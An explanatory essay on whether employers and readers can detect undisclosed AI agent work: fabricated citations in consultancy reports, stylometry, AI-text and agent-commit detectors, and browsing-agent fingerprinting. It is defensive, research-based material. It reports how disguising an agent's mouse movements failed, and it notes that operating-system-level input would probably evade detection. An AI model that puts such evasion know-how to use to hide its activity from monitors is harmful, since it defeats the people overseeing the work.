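Readers are better at catching false statements than at detecting undisclosed AI authorship. For example, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte A$440,000 for a report and published it in July 2025, apparently without noticing anything wrong. Newsday (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media. Deloitte ultimately gave a partial refund.

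Rudge recognised the errors because he knew the subject. According to Accounting Times, he found more than a dozen made-up points attributed to his own colleagues. The footnotes would have looked ordinary to a reader outside the field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). Deloitte replaced the report in early October with a version that had a rewritten reference list, and formally apologised to the head of the department on 14 October (Deloitte, 2025).

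References to papers that don't exist are strong evidence that someone used a language model, because people seldom invent a study and credit it to a real academic. But they reveal little about how much of the work the model did, since a consultant who only asked a chatbot for a few references could also end up citing fake papers.

A similar case in Western Australia shows even more clearly that errors in a report don't mean its use of AI was hidden. Deloitte charged the state A$166,000 for a study of merging three universities, and said in the report that it had used AI to gather research, summarise and proofread. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, writes that critics, starting with a post on Reddit, found references to sources that don't exist. Guardian Australia then found that an appendix gave the total of two costs as A$399 million, when they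 add up to A$659 million. Outsiders found these mistakes, even though the client knew that Deloitte had used AI.

*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a Canadian case in which false references were again the giveaway. A healthcare report for a provincial government cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. All three reports concerned public policy. At least the two Australian ones were on government websites, where specialists with no stake in the contract could read them, whereas the analyst's report has no such readers.

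The public cases also don't show how many AI-written reports had no errors, because nobody had a reason to investigate those. An experiment in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) suggests that error-free AI work is harder to recognise. Participants identified the AI origin of 58.6% of fake news texts from language models but only 44.6% of truthful ones, which is worse than guessing. An analyst who spends the two hours of checking on the references and totals therefore removes the clues a reader is most likely to notice.

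## Can software tell who, or what, produced a document?

Software can help determine whether the analyst wrote the monthly report and, separately, whether a language model did. *Stylometry*, the statistical comparison of writing style, addresses the first question, and AI-text detectors address the second. The answer to both is no if a colleague wrote the report as a favour, and partly yes if the analyst wrote it and a chatbot then rephrased every sentence.

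*I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) lists three related tasks: identifying which model wrote something, profiling an unknown author, and recognising work that a person and a model produced together. When the analyst edits an agent's draft, the result is joint work, which a yes-or-no test handles badly.

### How stylometry works

Writers constantly choose between expressions that mean the same thing. Juola (2017), in *Detecting Contract Cheating via Stylometric Methods*, gives the example of a fork, which may be "to", "on" or "at" the left of the plate. People make most of these choices out of habit, which can be counted. Juola also recounts a classic 1960s study of the *Federalist Papers*, essays on the proposed US constitution by Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay. Hamilton never wrote "whilst" and Madison never wrote "while". The papers of uncertain authorship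 contained only "whilst", which pointed to Madison.

A typical comparison has four steps:

1. Collect texts that each candidate author certainly wrote.
2. Count features in them. These are usually the most common words, such as "the" and "of", because the topic affects them little. Some programs also count punctuation, sentence lengths or short strings of letters.
3. Standardise the counts, so that very common words do not swamp the rest.
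4. Measure how far the disputed text lies from each author's known texts.

One of the most widely used measures of distance is Burrows's Delta, named after John Burrows. A tutorial from Programming Historian sets out the calculation. Each word gets a z-score, which shows how unusual an author's use of it is:

z = (word's share of the text − mean share across authors) ÷ standard deviation across authors

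The standard deviation measures how much the authors typically differ from the mean. Delta is then the average gap between two sets of z-scores:

Delta = average, over all the words, of |z in the disputed text − z in the author's known texts|

Suppose the analyst has two colleagues who write similar reports, and the manager compares this month's report with everyone's old ones, looking only at the use of three words. The z-scores are in brackets.

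| | "the" | "and" | "but" | Delta from the new report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's old reports | 5.5% (−1) | 3.0% (0) | 0.6% (+1) | 1.27 |
| Colleague B's old reports | 6.5% (+1) | 2.6% (−1) | 0.5% (0) | 0.40 |
| Colleague C's old reports | 6.0% (0) | 3.4% (+1) | 0.4% (−1) | 0.93 |
| Mean of the three | 6.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% | |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| New report | 6.4% (+0.8) | 2.8% (−0.5) | 0.45% (−0.5) | |

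In the new report, "the" makes up 6.4% of the words, which is 0.4 percentage points above the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives a z-score of 0.8. The analyst's usual z-score for "the" is −1, so the gap is 1.8. The gaps for "and" and "but" are 0.5 and 1.5, and the average of the three gaps is 1.27.

*Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (2026) points out that the mean cancels out when one z-score is subtracted from another. Delta is therefore the average difference in word use, measured in standard deviations. The analyst's gap for "the" is 0.9 percentage points, six times the 0.15-point gap for "but", yet the two gaps are nearly equal after standardising.

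The new report is closest in style to colleague B's work, but this doesn't show that B wrote it. Delta ranks only the authors the manager puts in, so one of them always comes out nearest, even if the true author is an agent that is not on the list. *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools* (2019) describes a way to adapt the method to a single suspect. The program compares the disputed text with the student's work and with work by a sample of other authors, and accepts the student as the author only if the student's work is nearest.

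Real comparisons use far more words, usually between 100 and 1,000, and the margins can still be thin. Programming Historian tests Delta on *Federalist* No. 64, which historians attribute to Jay, using the 30 most common words. Jay is the closest match with a score of 1.53, but the group of papers disputed between Hamilton and Madison scores 1.54 and Madison's own papers score 1.61. The tutorial warns that the test provides no meaningful evidence if a small change in the number of words changes the closest match.

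### Tests on bought essays

Juola proposed using stylometry to detect contract cheating. Over a term, a teacher collects several papers from each student. Software can then check whether a new paper is closer in style to the student's earlier work or to that of classmates. Unlike plagiarism software, it doesn't need to find the original source. Juola recommends running several different analyses and trusting the result only if they agree.

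Juola also considers two objections. A student's first paper has nothing to be compared with, though work from other courses and years would help. A student who always used the same ghostwriter would have a consistent style, but he thinks most essay companies cannot guarantee that one writer will stay available. He worries more about false positives and wants a person to examine every case under the university's normal procedures. That may be hard, because a program's evidence can be something like too many uses of the letters "nd", which means nothing to a human reader.

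Ison (2020), in *Detection of Online Contract Cheating Through Stylometry*, tested three free programs on passages of about 500 words from an aviation journal. Articles by one author stood in for a student's own work, and articles by other people stood in for bought essays. Average accuracy ranged from 33% to 88.9%:

- Signature, the simplest program, averaged 33.3% on single documents.
- JGAAP, which Juola helped to develop, reached 74.4% with one statistical method and 43.7% with another.
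- JStylo reached 86.3% and 88.9% with its two methods.

Even the best of these figures is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the test passages came from other authors, so the results are little guide to how often a program would wrongly flag an honest student's work. When Ison compared one document with one other, JGAAP was at most 25% accurate until a change of settings, including a switch to Burrows's Delta, raised that to 87.5%. Ison knew the true authors and so could see which settings worked, which an investigator with a disputed essay can't do. The passages were also by published academics, whose style is probably more consistent than a student's.

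The company behind Turnitin took the idea further with Authorship Investigate, which compares a student's submission with their previous work. In a trial of an early version, 24 experienced markers from five courses judged bundles of 20 assignments, 6 of them bought. They then read the tool's report on each assignment and could change their minds. Their accuracy at detecting contract cheating rose from 48% to 59%, with no significant change in false accusations. Turnitin funded the trial and employed one of the researchers, but agreed in advance that the results would be published either way. The gain was modest, and smaller than the one Dawson and Sutherland-Smith measured after their three-hour workshop, although the two studies used different markers and assignments.

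### The Northampton case

In September 2018 police told the University of Northampton that a student had made a series of payments to a British essay company. The university found that 8 of the student's 20 assignments over two years were ghost-written, mostly by finding the names of ghostwriters or of the company still in the files. The student had been careful to buy work at the level of their earlier grades, and only the unusually good master's dissertation had made tutors suspicious.

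Crockett and Best, in *Stylometric Comparison of Professionally Ghost-Written and Student-Written Assignments*, then compared all 20 assignments by the frequency of common words and word pairs. Most of the assignments fell into four groups. The three known to come from the same company grouped with a fourth of unknown origin. The bachelor's dissertation, which nobody had previously suspected, grouped with the ghost-written master's dissertation even though their subjects were different. Crockett and Best concluded that seven more assignments were very probably ghost-written, and described this as evidence on the balance of probabilities, not proof.

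The comparison could show that several people had written the assignments, but not which, if any, the student had written, because no assignment was certainly the student's own. Crockett later analysed the same 20 assignments in *Forensic Assignment Stylometry*, using a measure based on how rare each word is. The main groups reappeared, but five assignments that had seemed to be the student's own now grouped with a known ghostwriter's. In Crockett's experience, different analyses very rarely agree about every assignment, and sometimes they contradict each other completely.

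### Would it work on an employee?

An employer seems better placed than a university. Someone who has written a monthly report for two years has left 24 long documents on similar topics, and stylometry works best with many samples of the same kind of writing. But there are several reasons to expect worse results at work:

- *Templates.* Crockett notes that students who answer the same brief are all trying to write the same ideal assignment, which suppresses their individual style. A monthly report with fixed headings and stock phrases goes further. If half of its sentences come from a template, the program is largely measuring the template, which an agent can follow as well as the analyst.
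- *Several hands.* Colleagues add paragraphs, and managers rewrite summaries. The old reports may be a record of how the team writes.
- *AI text in the samples.* Any report from 2023 onwards may contain text from a chatbot. If an agent wrote the old reports too, the program will find that the styles match.
- *One permanent ghostwriter.* Juola's answer to the student who always uses the same writer was that essay companies can't guarantee one. An agent is available every month.
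- *Imitation.* An agent with access to the analyst's old reports can imitate them. Ison's pilot did not test a writer with that advantage, and nor did the Turnitin trial, so their accuracy figures are probably too high for this case.

A person's style can also change for innocent reasons. Crockett warns that students' writing matures over a degree and varies between essays and technical reports. An analyst who starts writing for the board instead of the sales team will change style too.

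Stylometry may work better on writing that nobody edits. Juola describes Envelope, a program for deciding whether two English emails have the same author, which succeeded in controlled tests. This approach would suit the case of a customer-service worker who handed the whole queue to an agent last month, since the firm has thousands of the worker's earlier messages. But many of these messages are short, and some firms require standard replies. A sudden change in style across the queue would be a good reason to ask the worker about it, but it would not show whether an agent, a new script or a grammar checker had caused the change.

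### Is code more distinctive?

Programmers also have habits, such as how they name things and lay out their code. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained language models to identify which of 463 developers had written each of 12,000 pieces of code from six collections. The best model for each collection got 96% to 100% right on the five from the code-sharing site GitHub and a Google programming contest, but only 74% on the sixth, from the practice site LeetCode.

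LeetCode is harder because its solutions are short and its users tend to solve each problem in the same efficient way. The best model identified the author of about half of the shortest LeetCode snippets and about four in five medium-length ones. Code written at work may be similarly uniform, because many teams have style guides and software that formats everyone's code alike. Like Delta, these models choose from a fixed list of people, so if Olsen's agent wrote a program for the roofing company, a model trained on code by the company's developers would attribute it to one of them.

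Other researchers have looked for the agent's own habits. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) examined 33,580 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project. Its program identified which of five agents had made each request, with an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number, with a maximum of 100%. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* reports up to 95.4% accuracy at naming the model that wrote a C program. *AICD Bench* (2026) argues that naming individual models is becoming impractical as their number grows, and aims to identify families of models instead. All of these tests start from code already known to be written by AI, so they don't address an employer's question of whether a developer secretly used it.

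Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, used a program to distinguish agents' pull requests from 6,618 written by people, after removing labels such as "Generated with Claude Code". The program separated the two groups with an F1 of 0.89 on a balanced sample. Almost all of the information that distinguished the agents came from the descriptions and messages that accompany the code, rather than the code itself.

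Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a harder and more realistic test in *Agent or Human?*. They collected 7.8 million *commits* (saved sets of changes with a short message) from 1,226 projects and removed the agents' signatures. In the most recent period, agents had made 5.9% of the commits. The best detector had an AUC of 0.859, meaning it scored a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human one about 86% of the time. But when it had to flag individual commits, at most 33% of those it flagged were made by agents.

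Some of the apparent false alarms may be real agent commits whose developers had turned the signature off, so the true share could be higher. Even so, a manager who confronted every flagged developer would often be accusing the wrong person. The other results also give little reason for optimism:

- Most of the signal came from the length of the message and the size of the change. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words and a typical human one had 10. With the code alone, the AUC fell to 0.716.
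- When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data, one detector scored 0.524 on its commits, where 0.5 is pure guessing.
- The AUC for GitHub Copilot's agent fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of its commits followed a recognisable template.

Horikawa and colleagues conclude that such scores can help to choose which commits to review, but cannot replace a record made at the time. They also describe a dispute that no detector has settled. The maintainer of an open-source media player rejected a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, calling it likely AI-generated. The contributor claimed to have used AI only for autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the commits carried no agent signature, and the available evidence doesn't show who was right.

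### How AI-text detectors work

An AI-text detector needs no samples of the analyst's writing. Its makers train it in advance, roughly as follows:

1. They collect many texts by people and many by language models, each with the correct label.
2. A neural network reads each text and produces a score, for example between 0 for human and 1 for AI.
3. Whenever the score is far from the correct label, the training program adjusts the network slightly. After many repetitions, the network has picked up patterns that separate the two groups.
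4. A user submits a new text. If its score is above a threshold, often 0.5, the detector flags it.

An AI detector estimates how closely a document resembles AI-written text. Plagiarism software can show a lecturer the page a student copied, but a detector has no original to show, and an innocent writer can't easily refute its score.

*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) reports that Pangram labels text as likely AI, unlikely AI or mixed, with a confidence score, while GPTZero divides 100% between AI, human and mixed. Two studies from 2026 tested both products and found very different results depending on the kind of text.

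| Texts | Source of the figures | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 human texts from a standard test set | Allaham and Diakopoulos | 0% | 0% |
| 200 AI texts of similar kinds | Allaham and Diakopoulos | 100% | 100% |
| 105 articles from websites that reporters had linked to AI content | Allaham and Diakopoulos | 69% | 70% |
| 306 research abstracts from 2013–2015 | Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
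| 336 research abstracts from 2023–2025 | Karr and colleagues | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| The 2013–2015 abstracts after AI editing | Karr and colleagues | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| The 2023–2025 abstracts after AI editing | Karr and colleagues | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstracts that AI wrote from the 2023–2025 articles | Karr and colleagues | 97.3% | 85.1% |

The perfect scores come from texts written entirely by people or entirely by AI. On the 105 articles, both detectors missed about 30%, and they disagreed on 19. Allaham and Diakopoulos could only presume that AI had written all 105, so people may have written some of the articles the detectors missed.

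Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, edit published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and also write a new abstract from each full article. They call the editing light, but they told the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, not just correct the grammar. A grammar check alone would probably trigger fewer flags.

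Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older abstracts, which makes a false-alarm rate above about 1% unlikely for text of this kind. This agrees with Pangram's low false-alarm rate in the newspaper audit. The flags on recent abstracts are harder to interpret because nobody knows which authors used AI. Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts but only 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, and they regard the uneven rates as a problem with the detectors. But theologians presumably used long words in 2013 too, and neither detector flagged any of the older theology abstracts. Much of the recent difference between the fields may therefore come from AI use.

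Changing the threshold doesn't help much. When Karr and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of recent abstracts that Pangram flagged fell only from 15.8% to 14.9%, and the share of edited abstracts it flagged fell from 85.1% to 79.8%. Rewriting AI text lowers the chance of detection, sometimes almost to zero.

Newspaper articles and abstracts are also continuous prose, and the analyst's report would give a detector much less to read.

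### Writers using a second language

Early detectors often mistook the writing of people who use English as a second language for AI output. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays, but they correctly classified nearly all of a set of essays by American schoolchildren. Many early detectors were more likely to flag text if a language model could easily predict its words, and people with smaller vocabularies tend to choose more predictable words.

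Newer detectors that learn from labelled examples may have largely eliminated bias against non-native writers. Pangram's makers reported in 2024 that their detector showed none. But they were testing their own product, and Karr and colleagues' study can't confirm the result because it did not test multilingual writers. The near-zero false-alarm rates for published prose may therefore not apply to an employer's reports in a country where most staff write English as a second language.

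Even a detector without this bias could treat these employees unequally. Suppose a firm lets staff correct their English with a chatbot. An analyst from Madrid uses it on every paragraph, while a colleague from Manchester rarely needs it. Both do their own analysis. If the detector treats their reports as it treated the edited abstracts, the analyst from Madrid will face suspicion much more often.

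### What a flag means where AI is allowed

A detector looks for signs that a model shaped the wording. When an employer permits AI help, those signs don't establish undisclosed delegation, which depends on how much of the work the agent did and what the worker told the employer. The wording doesn't reveal either.

Suppose a manager has 200 reports. For 100 of them, analysts did the work and a chatbot edited the text, as the firm allows. An agent did everything for the other 100. If Pangram flagged reports at the same rates as the recent abstracts, it would flag 80 of the edited reports and 97 of the agent's reports. Of the 177 flags, 45% would fall on analysts who had done nothing wrong, so a flag would raise the probability that a report was delegated only from 50% to 55%. GPTZero would do better because it flags fewer edited texts, but 36% of its flags would still fall on honest analysts.

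The detector would also miss an agent that did all the analysis if the analyst then wrote the commentary by hand.

Even if software could identify an agent's work, it could not tell from the document whether the person who submitted it had disclosed using the agent. If two analysts submitted identical reports from the same agent but only one had told the manager, both reports would receive the same score.

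A detector's flag is stronger evidence of a breach when the client has banned AI outright, as a magazine might when it commissions a personal essay. AI editing and AI drafting would then both break the agreement, so it matters less that a detector confuses them. If the false-alarm rate were as low as it was on the older abstracts, a high score on a long passage of ordinary prose would be strong evidence that the writer had used AI, though not of how much the model had contributed.

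## What traces do agents leave on devices and accounts, and may employers look for them?

Readers can rarely tell from a report's wording who did the work, but the computers involved keep records of log-ins, connections and files. Long before AI agents existed, employers used such records to catch workers who had secretly handed their jobs to other people.

### The developer who hired a contractor

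According to CIO, the security staff of a large US infrastructure company began watching the logs of its VPN, the encrypted connection remote workers use to reach a company's network, in May 2012. They found an open connection from Shenyang, China, under the name of one of the company's software developers, while he was sitting at his desk in the US office. Logging in required a password and a code from a physical security token, so the company suspected malicious software and called in investigators from the telecoms company Verizon.

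The Next Web's *Verizon finds US developer outsourced his job to China* (2013) describes a developer who mailed his security token to a Chinese consulting firm, which logged in as him and did his work while he browsed Reddit, eBay and Facebook. The VPN logs went back six months and showed a connection from Shenyang almost every day, sometimes for the whole working day. Verizon also found hundreds of PDF invoices from the firm on his hard disk.

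*US Software Developer Caught Outsourcing His Job to China* (Kim, 2013) reports that the developer denied everything until investigators showed him invoices they had recovered from deleted disk space. The company dismissed him for breaking its internal rules. His reviews had been excellent for several years and had called him the best developer in the building, so a manager who judged only the code had no reason to suspect him.

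Kim and The Next Web give the contractor's fee as about $50,000 a year, less than a fifth of what the developer earned, while The Register's *Outsourcing your own job much more common than first thought* (2013) puts it at a third of his salary. The whole story comes from Verizon, which named neither the company nor the developer. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) noted that Verizon's own account was no longer available online.

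After the story appeared, other companies phoned Verizon to ask whether the case was theirs. Bryan Sartin, who directed Verizon's investigations, told The Register that this kind of outsourcing was especially common among contractors and freelancers. He advised employers to check where each worker's log-ins came from.

That check would catch few people who use AI agents, because an agent on a worker's own laptop already connects from the right place with the right password. Verizon's investigator Andrew Valentine told ABC News that the developer should have set up a server at home and had the contractor connect through it, so that the traffic seemed to come from his house. A worker who uses an agent doesn't need that setup, doesn't have to mail anyone a security token, and pays only for a software subscription.

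### Four places an agent can run

What an employer can see depends mainly on where the agent runs.

| Where the agent runs | What the employer can usually see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's device | Installed programs, connections to an AI provider, files the agent opened or changed | What the worker asked for, unless the firm records it or the agent saves it |
| An account the employer pays for | Who used it, when and how much, and on some business plans the conversations | What the worker did with the output |
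| A personal account in the cloud, opened at work | That the device connected to the service, for how long, and how much data it sent | The instructions and answers, unless the firm decrypts traffic or takes screenshots |
| A private computer | Files that leave the firm and files that come back | Everything in between |

The employer's own device holds the most traces. Some coding agents save a transcript of each session to disk, and many programs record when a file changed. If the analyst's agent wrote 30 pages of the monthly report in 20 minutes and the analyst then only corrected six figures, a firm with those records would know roughly how the two had divided the work.

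Conversations in an account that the employer pays for may include the worker's request to the agent. A prompt such as "Write the July report from these tables" is strong evidence that the agent wrote the first draft, but it doesn't show whether the manager knew. Workers can usually guess that their employer can see these conversations, so someone who wants to hide their use of an agent has good reason to use another account.

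An agent run from a personal cloud account works on the provider's computers. The firm's network may record that the analyst's laptop spent three hours connected to a chatbot's website, as the logs at Pivot Creative Media did when an employee there tried out Claude. That record could look similar whether the analyst was looking up synonyms or supervising an agent. If the analyst gives the cloud agent a password to the firm's systems, however, the agent logs in from a data centre, and the log shows a connection from an unexpected place, like the one from Shenyang.

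An agent on a private computer leaves the fewest traces. Suppose an analyst emails sales figures home, has an agent write the report, and sends back the finished file. The firm may notice the outgoing figures, because many companies run software that looks for confidential files leaving the network. It may also see from the document's history that all the text was pasted at once, but people who draft in another program do that too. Clients of freelancers are nearly always in this position, since the freelancer owns the computer and the accounts.

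Closer watching of company devices can therefore push delegation onto private ones, where the employer sees less and its data is less safe.

### Recognising an agent by how it types and clicks

Some workers delegate work inside websites that the employer controls. For example, a customer-service queue is often a web page, and a *browsing agent*, which operates a web browser for its user, can open it under the worker's account, read each message and type the reply. The log then shows the worker's name and perhaps the expected IP address. The *behavioural fingerprint*, the pattern of typing, scrolling and mouse movement by which a website can recognise a user or a program, may still differ.

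Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, tested how distinctive this pattern is. They built a website for booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. Seven browsing agents, including OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, completed 1,000 trials each, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. A script on the pages recorded browser data, such as screen size, fonts and time zone, and how each visitor behaved. They then trained a program on 80% of the sessions and had it classify each remaining session as the work of a person or of one of the seven agents.

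The table gives the program's F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. The last column shows its scores when it was trained on only two of the tasks and tested on the third.

| Data the program used | F1 on familiar tasks | F1 on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser data | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Behaviour worked well for detection because agents do not use a mouse and keyboard as people do. Their pointer jumped straight to each button instead of travelling across the screen, and they scrolled in sudden jumps. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text instead of typing it, and ChatGPT Agent used the Windows paste shortcut even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac. Manus did type, with about 1.4 milliseconds between keys. The students typed far more slowly and less regularly, and often pressed one key before releasing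 the last.

Browser data worked less well because an agent on a user's computer shares that computer's settings. On the same Mac, Atlas, Claude and an open-source agent called Browser Use looked identical. Browser data would be even less useful to an employer than it was to Wang and colleagues. The students in their study used different computers from the ones that ran the agents, whereas an agent in a worker's own browser would report nearly the same settings as the worker. Cloud agents are easier to spot. Manus, for example, nearly always appeared as a Linux machine, which would be unusual for a worker who normally uses a Windows laptop.

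The score also counts cases where the program mistook one agent for another, which an employer would not care about, so the drop on new tasks is less damaging than it looks. The comparison group is a bigger problem. Customer-service staff paste standard replies all day, and a password manager fills in a box all at once, much as some agents do. The students did neither as part of a job, so a firm would need recordings of its own staff to estimate how many innocent people such a program would flag.

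Wang and colleagues also turned on the AI bot controls in the free service of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. The controls fully blocked Manus, but the other six agents finished all the tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of known bots, so it was probably caught because it identified itself. The test did not include Cloudflare's paid products, which may do better.

### Why bot filters let agents through

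Most commercial filters sort visitors into people and bots, and the bots are usually simple scripts. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, a study from the Technical University of Munich, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested how filters of this type handle AI agents. They trained four programs on recordings of people and on simulated bots, then ran them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude had operated a Chrome browser. Three of the programs classified 39.1%, 34.5% and 30.0% of the agent sessions as human. The fourth caught all of them, but Choudhary and colleagues think this was a coincidence, because the agent sessions lacked signals, such as scrolling, that the program had learned to expect from people.

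Adding agent sessions to the training data as a third category fixed this. The programs then recognised every agent in the test data in all 30 repetitions of the experiment.

Choudhary and colleagues then tried to disguise the agent. They gave its pointer curved paths, human-like click lengths and random pauses. They had another AI model generate realistic mouse movements, and finally replayed movements recorded from real people. The programs still recognised every session, including all 524 with replayed movements.

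The disguises failed because Claude controlled the browser through Playwright, software that sends commands to the browser directly, without a mouse or keyboard. A person using a mouse produces a constant stream of small movement signals and clicks that vary slightly in length, while Playwright produces few movement signals and clicks of nearly identical length. Together, the rate of movement signals and the variation in click length were enough to separate every agent session from the human and bot sessions in the test data.

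The program had therefore learned to recognise Playwright, not AI. Several popular agents use Playwright or something similar, and Choudhary and colleagues expect the same signs in software that controls browsers through the same channel, but they tested only one model and one way of controlling a browser. They say an agent would probably avoid detection if it sent its clicks and keystrokes through the computer's operating system, as some agents already do. A customer-service worker who happened to choose such an agent could go undetected without knowing any of this.

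The human recordings are also narrow. They came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to check that a visitor is human, which involved moving a mouse but no typing or scrolling. Agents were just as easy to recognise when Choudhary and colleagues left out every typing and scrolling measurement. But someone solving a mouse puzzle moves the pointer a great deal, while an experienced clerk may go through a form with the Tab key and hardly touch the mouse. The study can't show how often the program would mistake that clerk for an agent.

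### Agents that sign their requests

An agent can also identify itself. Under a proposed internet standard called Web Bot Auth, which Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out in a September draft, the process works like this:

1. The agent's provider creates a pair of digital keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address that it controls.
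2. Each time the agent asks a website for a page, it attaches a signature made with the secret key, an expiry time and the address of the published key.
3. The website fetches the published key and checks that it matches the signature.
4. If it does, the website knows that the request came from someone who holds that provider's secret key, and can let it in, limit it or block it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the browser signs its requests and that the key for checking the signatures can be found at chatgpt.com. The signatures are meant to help websites let the browser in, not to help employers check on staff. But if a customer-service worker used this browser to answer the queue, the firm's website could record OpenAI's signature next to the worker's log-in. That would be better evidence of an agent than any pattern of mouse movements, because the signature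 is hard for anyone else to fake.

Meunier and Major write that clients can choose whether to sign their requests, and that the protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* names ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first agents in its programme for signed traffic. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern, four of the seven agents in their study, as examples that do not take part. A worker who wants to hide an agent can pick one of those. Because people don't sign their requests either, a missing signature doesn't show whether a request came from an agent or a person.

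The signature does not identify the person giving the instructions. It also would not help the analyst's manager, because an agent that writes a monthly report from a file of sales figures may never visit the firm's website.

### Measuring activity instead

Many employers measure whether staff seem busy rather than whether they use agents. Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024) reports that the US bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen people from its wealth and investment-management unit in May 2024. The bank's regulatory filings gave the reason as "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work". Devices that simulate activity by moving the mouse cost less than $20 at the time. The filings did not make clear whether the employees were working from home.

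The Wells Fargo employees allegedly faked activity without doing the work. In secret delegation, the agent often delivers real work while the worker's mouse is idle, so an activity monitor might flag an analyst who leaves an agent running in the cloud. It would be just as likely to flag an analyst who spends the morning reading a printed contract, and it would miss one who uses the time saved by an agent to type emails to friends.

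Monitoring also burdens workers who are not hiding anything. A meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues in *Personnel Psychology*, covering 94 samples and 23,461 workers, found no evidence that electronically monitoring workers' performance improved it. Monitoring raised stress whatever form it took, although workers had more positive attitudes when employers were open about it and intruded less.

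These studies measured performance and stress but not secret delegation, so monitoring might still deter some workers from using a hidden agent. An employer would have to weigh that benefit against the stress on everyone else. At the low end of the range estimated earlier, where 2% of staff delegate secretly, 49 of every 50 monitored workers would be under monitoring for something they don't do.

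### European limits

In Europe an employer needs a good reason to monitor staff and usually has to tell them beforehand. The leading case concerns Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian whose company dismissed him in 2007. According to the American Society of International Law, he had set up a Yahoo Messenger account to help clients, and the company monitored it and found conversations with his brother and fiancée. He knew that the company banned private use of its equipment.

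In 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania's courts had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence. They had not established whether the company had warned him that it might monitor his messages and read their contents. The European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) stresses that employers may still monitor communications and dismiss people for private internet use. National courts, however, should consider six questions:

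1. Did the employer clearly tell the employee in advance that monitoring was possible, and what kind?
2. How far did the monitoring go, how long did it last, and how many people saw the results? Did it cover only the flow of messages or also their contents?
3. Did the employer have legitimate reasons? Reading contents needs weightier ones.
4. Could a less intrusive method have achieved the same aim?
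5. What happened to the employee as a result, and did the employer use the findings for its stated purpose?
6. Did the employee have adequate safeguards, above all against an employer reading contents without warning?

The distinction between flow and contents fits AI agents well. A log showing that the analyst's laptop exchanged data with an AI service on three afternoons is flow data. The analyst's instructions to the agent are contents, which the law protects most. They are also much better evidence of delegation, so an employer has the most reason to read them. People also tell chatbots about their health and their marriages, sometimes in the same account that they use for work. A firm that suspects one report would have a better case for asking about it, or for checking the file's history, than for reading six months of conversations.

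On 19 December 2024 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined an estate agency €40,000 for excessive monitoring of employees. Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that software on the company's computers recorded inactivity whenever an employee had not touched the keyboard or mouse for 3 to 15 minutes, depending on the setting. At the 3-minute setting, someone who read a document for 20 minutes without scrolling would be recorded as inactive for 17 of them. According to Arthur Cox, a law firm, the company could deduct idle time from an employee's pay unless the employee justified it or made up the time. PILA's *French supervisory body fines real estate company for excessive employee monitoring* (2025) adds that the software tracked websites and programs and regularly took screenshots. Software like this could well reveal an AI agent, but it would also record everything else on the screen.

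Amazon did better. In December 2023 the CNIL fined its French warehouse business €32 million, partly over three measurements from the handheld scanners that warehouse workers use. Law Society of Ireland's *Watching the clock* describes them:

- an error message when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one
- a signal when a scanner was idle for ten minutes or more
- a signal for interruptions of between one and ten minutes

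The CNIL considered all three excessive, partly because Amazon already had many other live measurements. Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted all three. *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), ACA-Europe's digest of European rulings, reports that the court found they did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required. But the court ruled that Amazon could not keep all of the measurements for 31 days without distinguishing between their purposes, and set the fine at €15 million.

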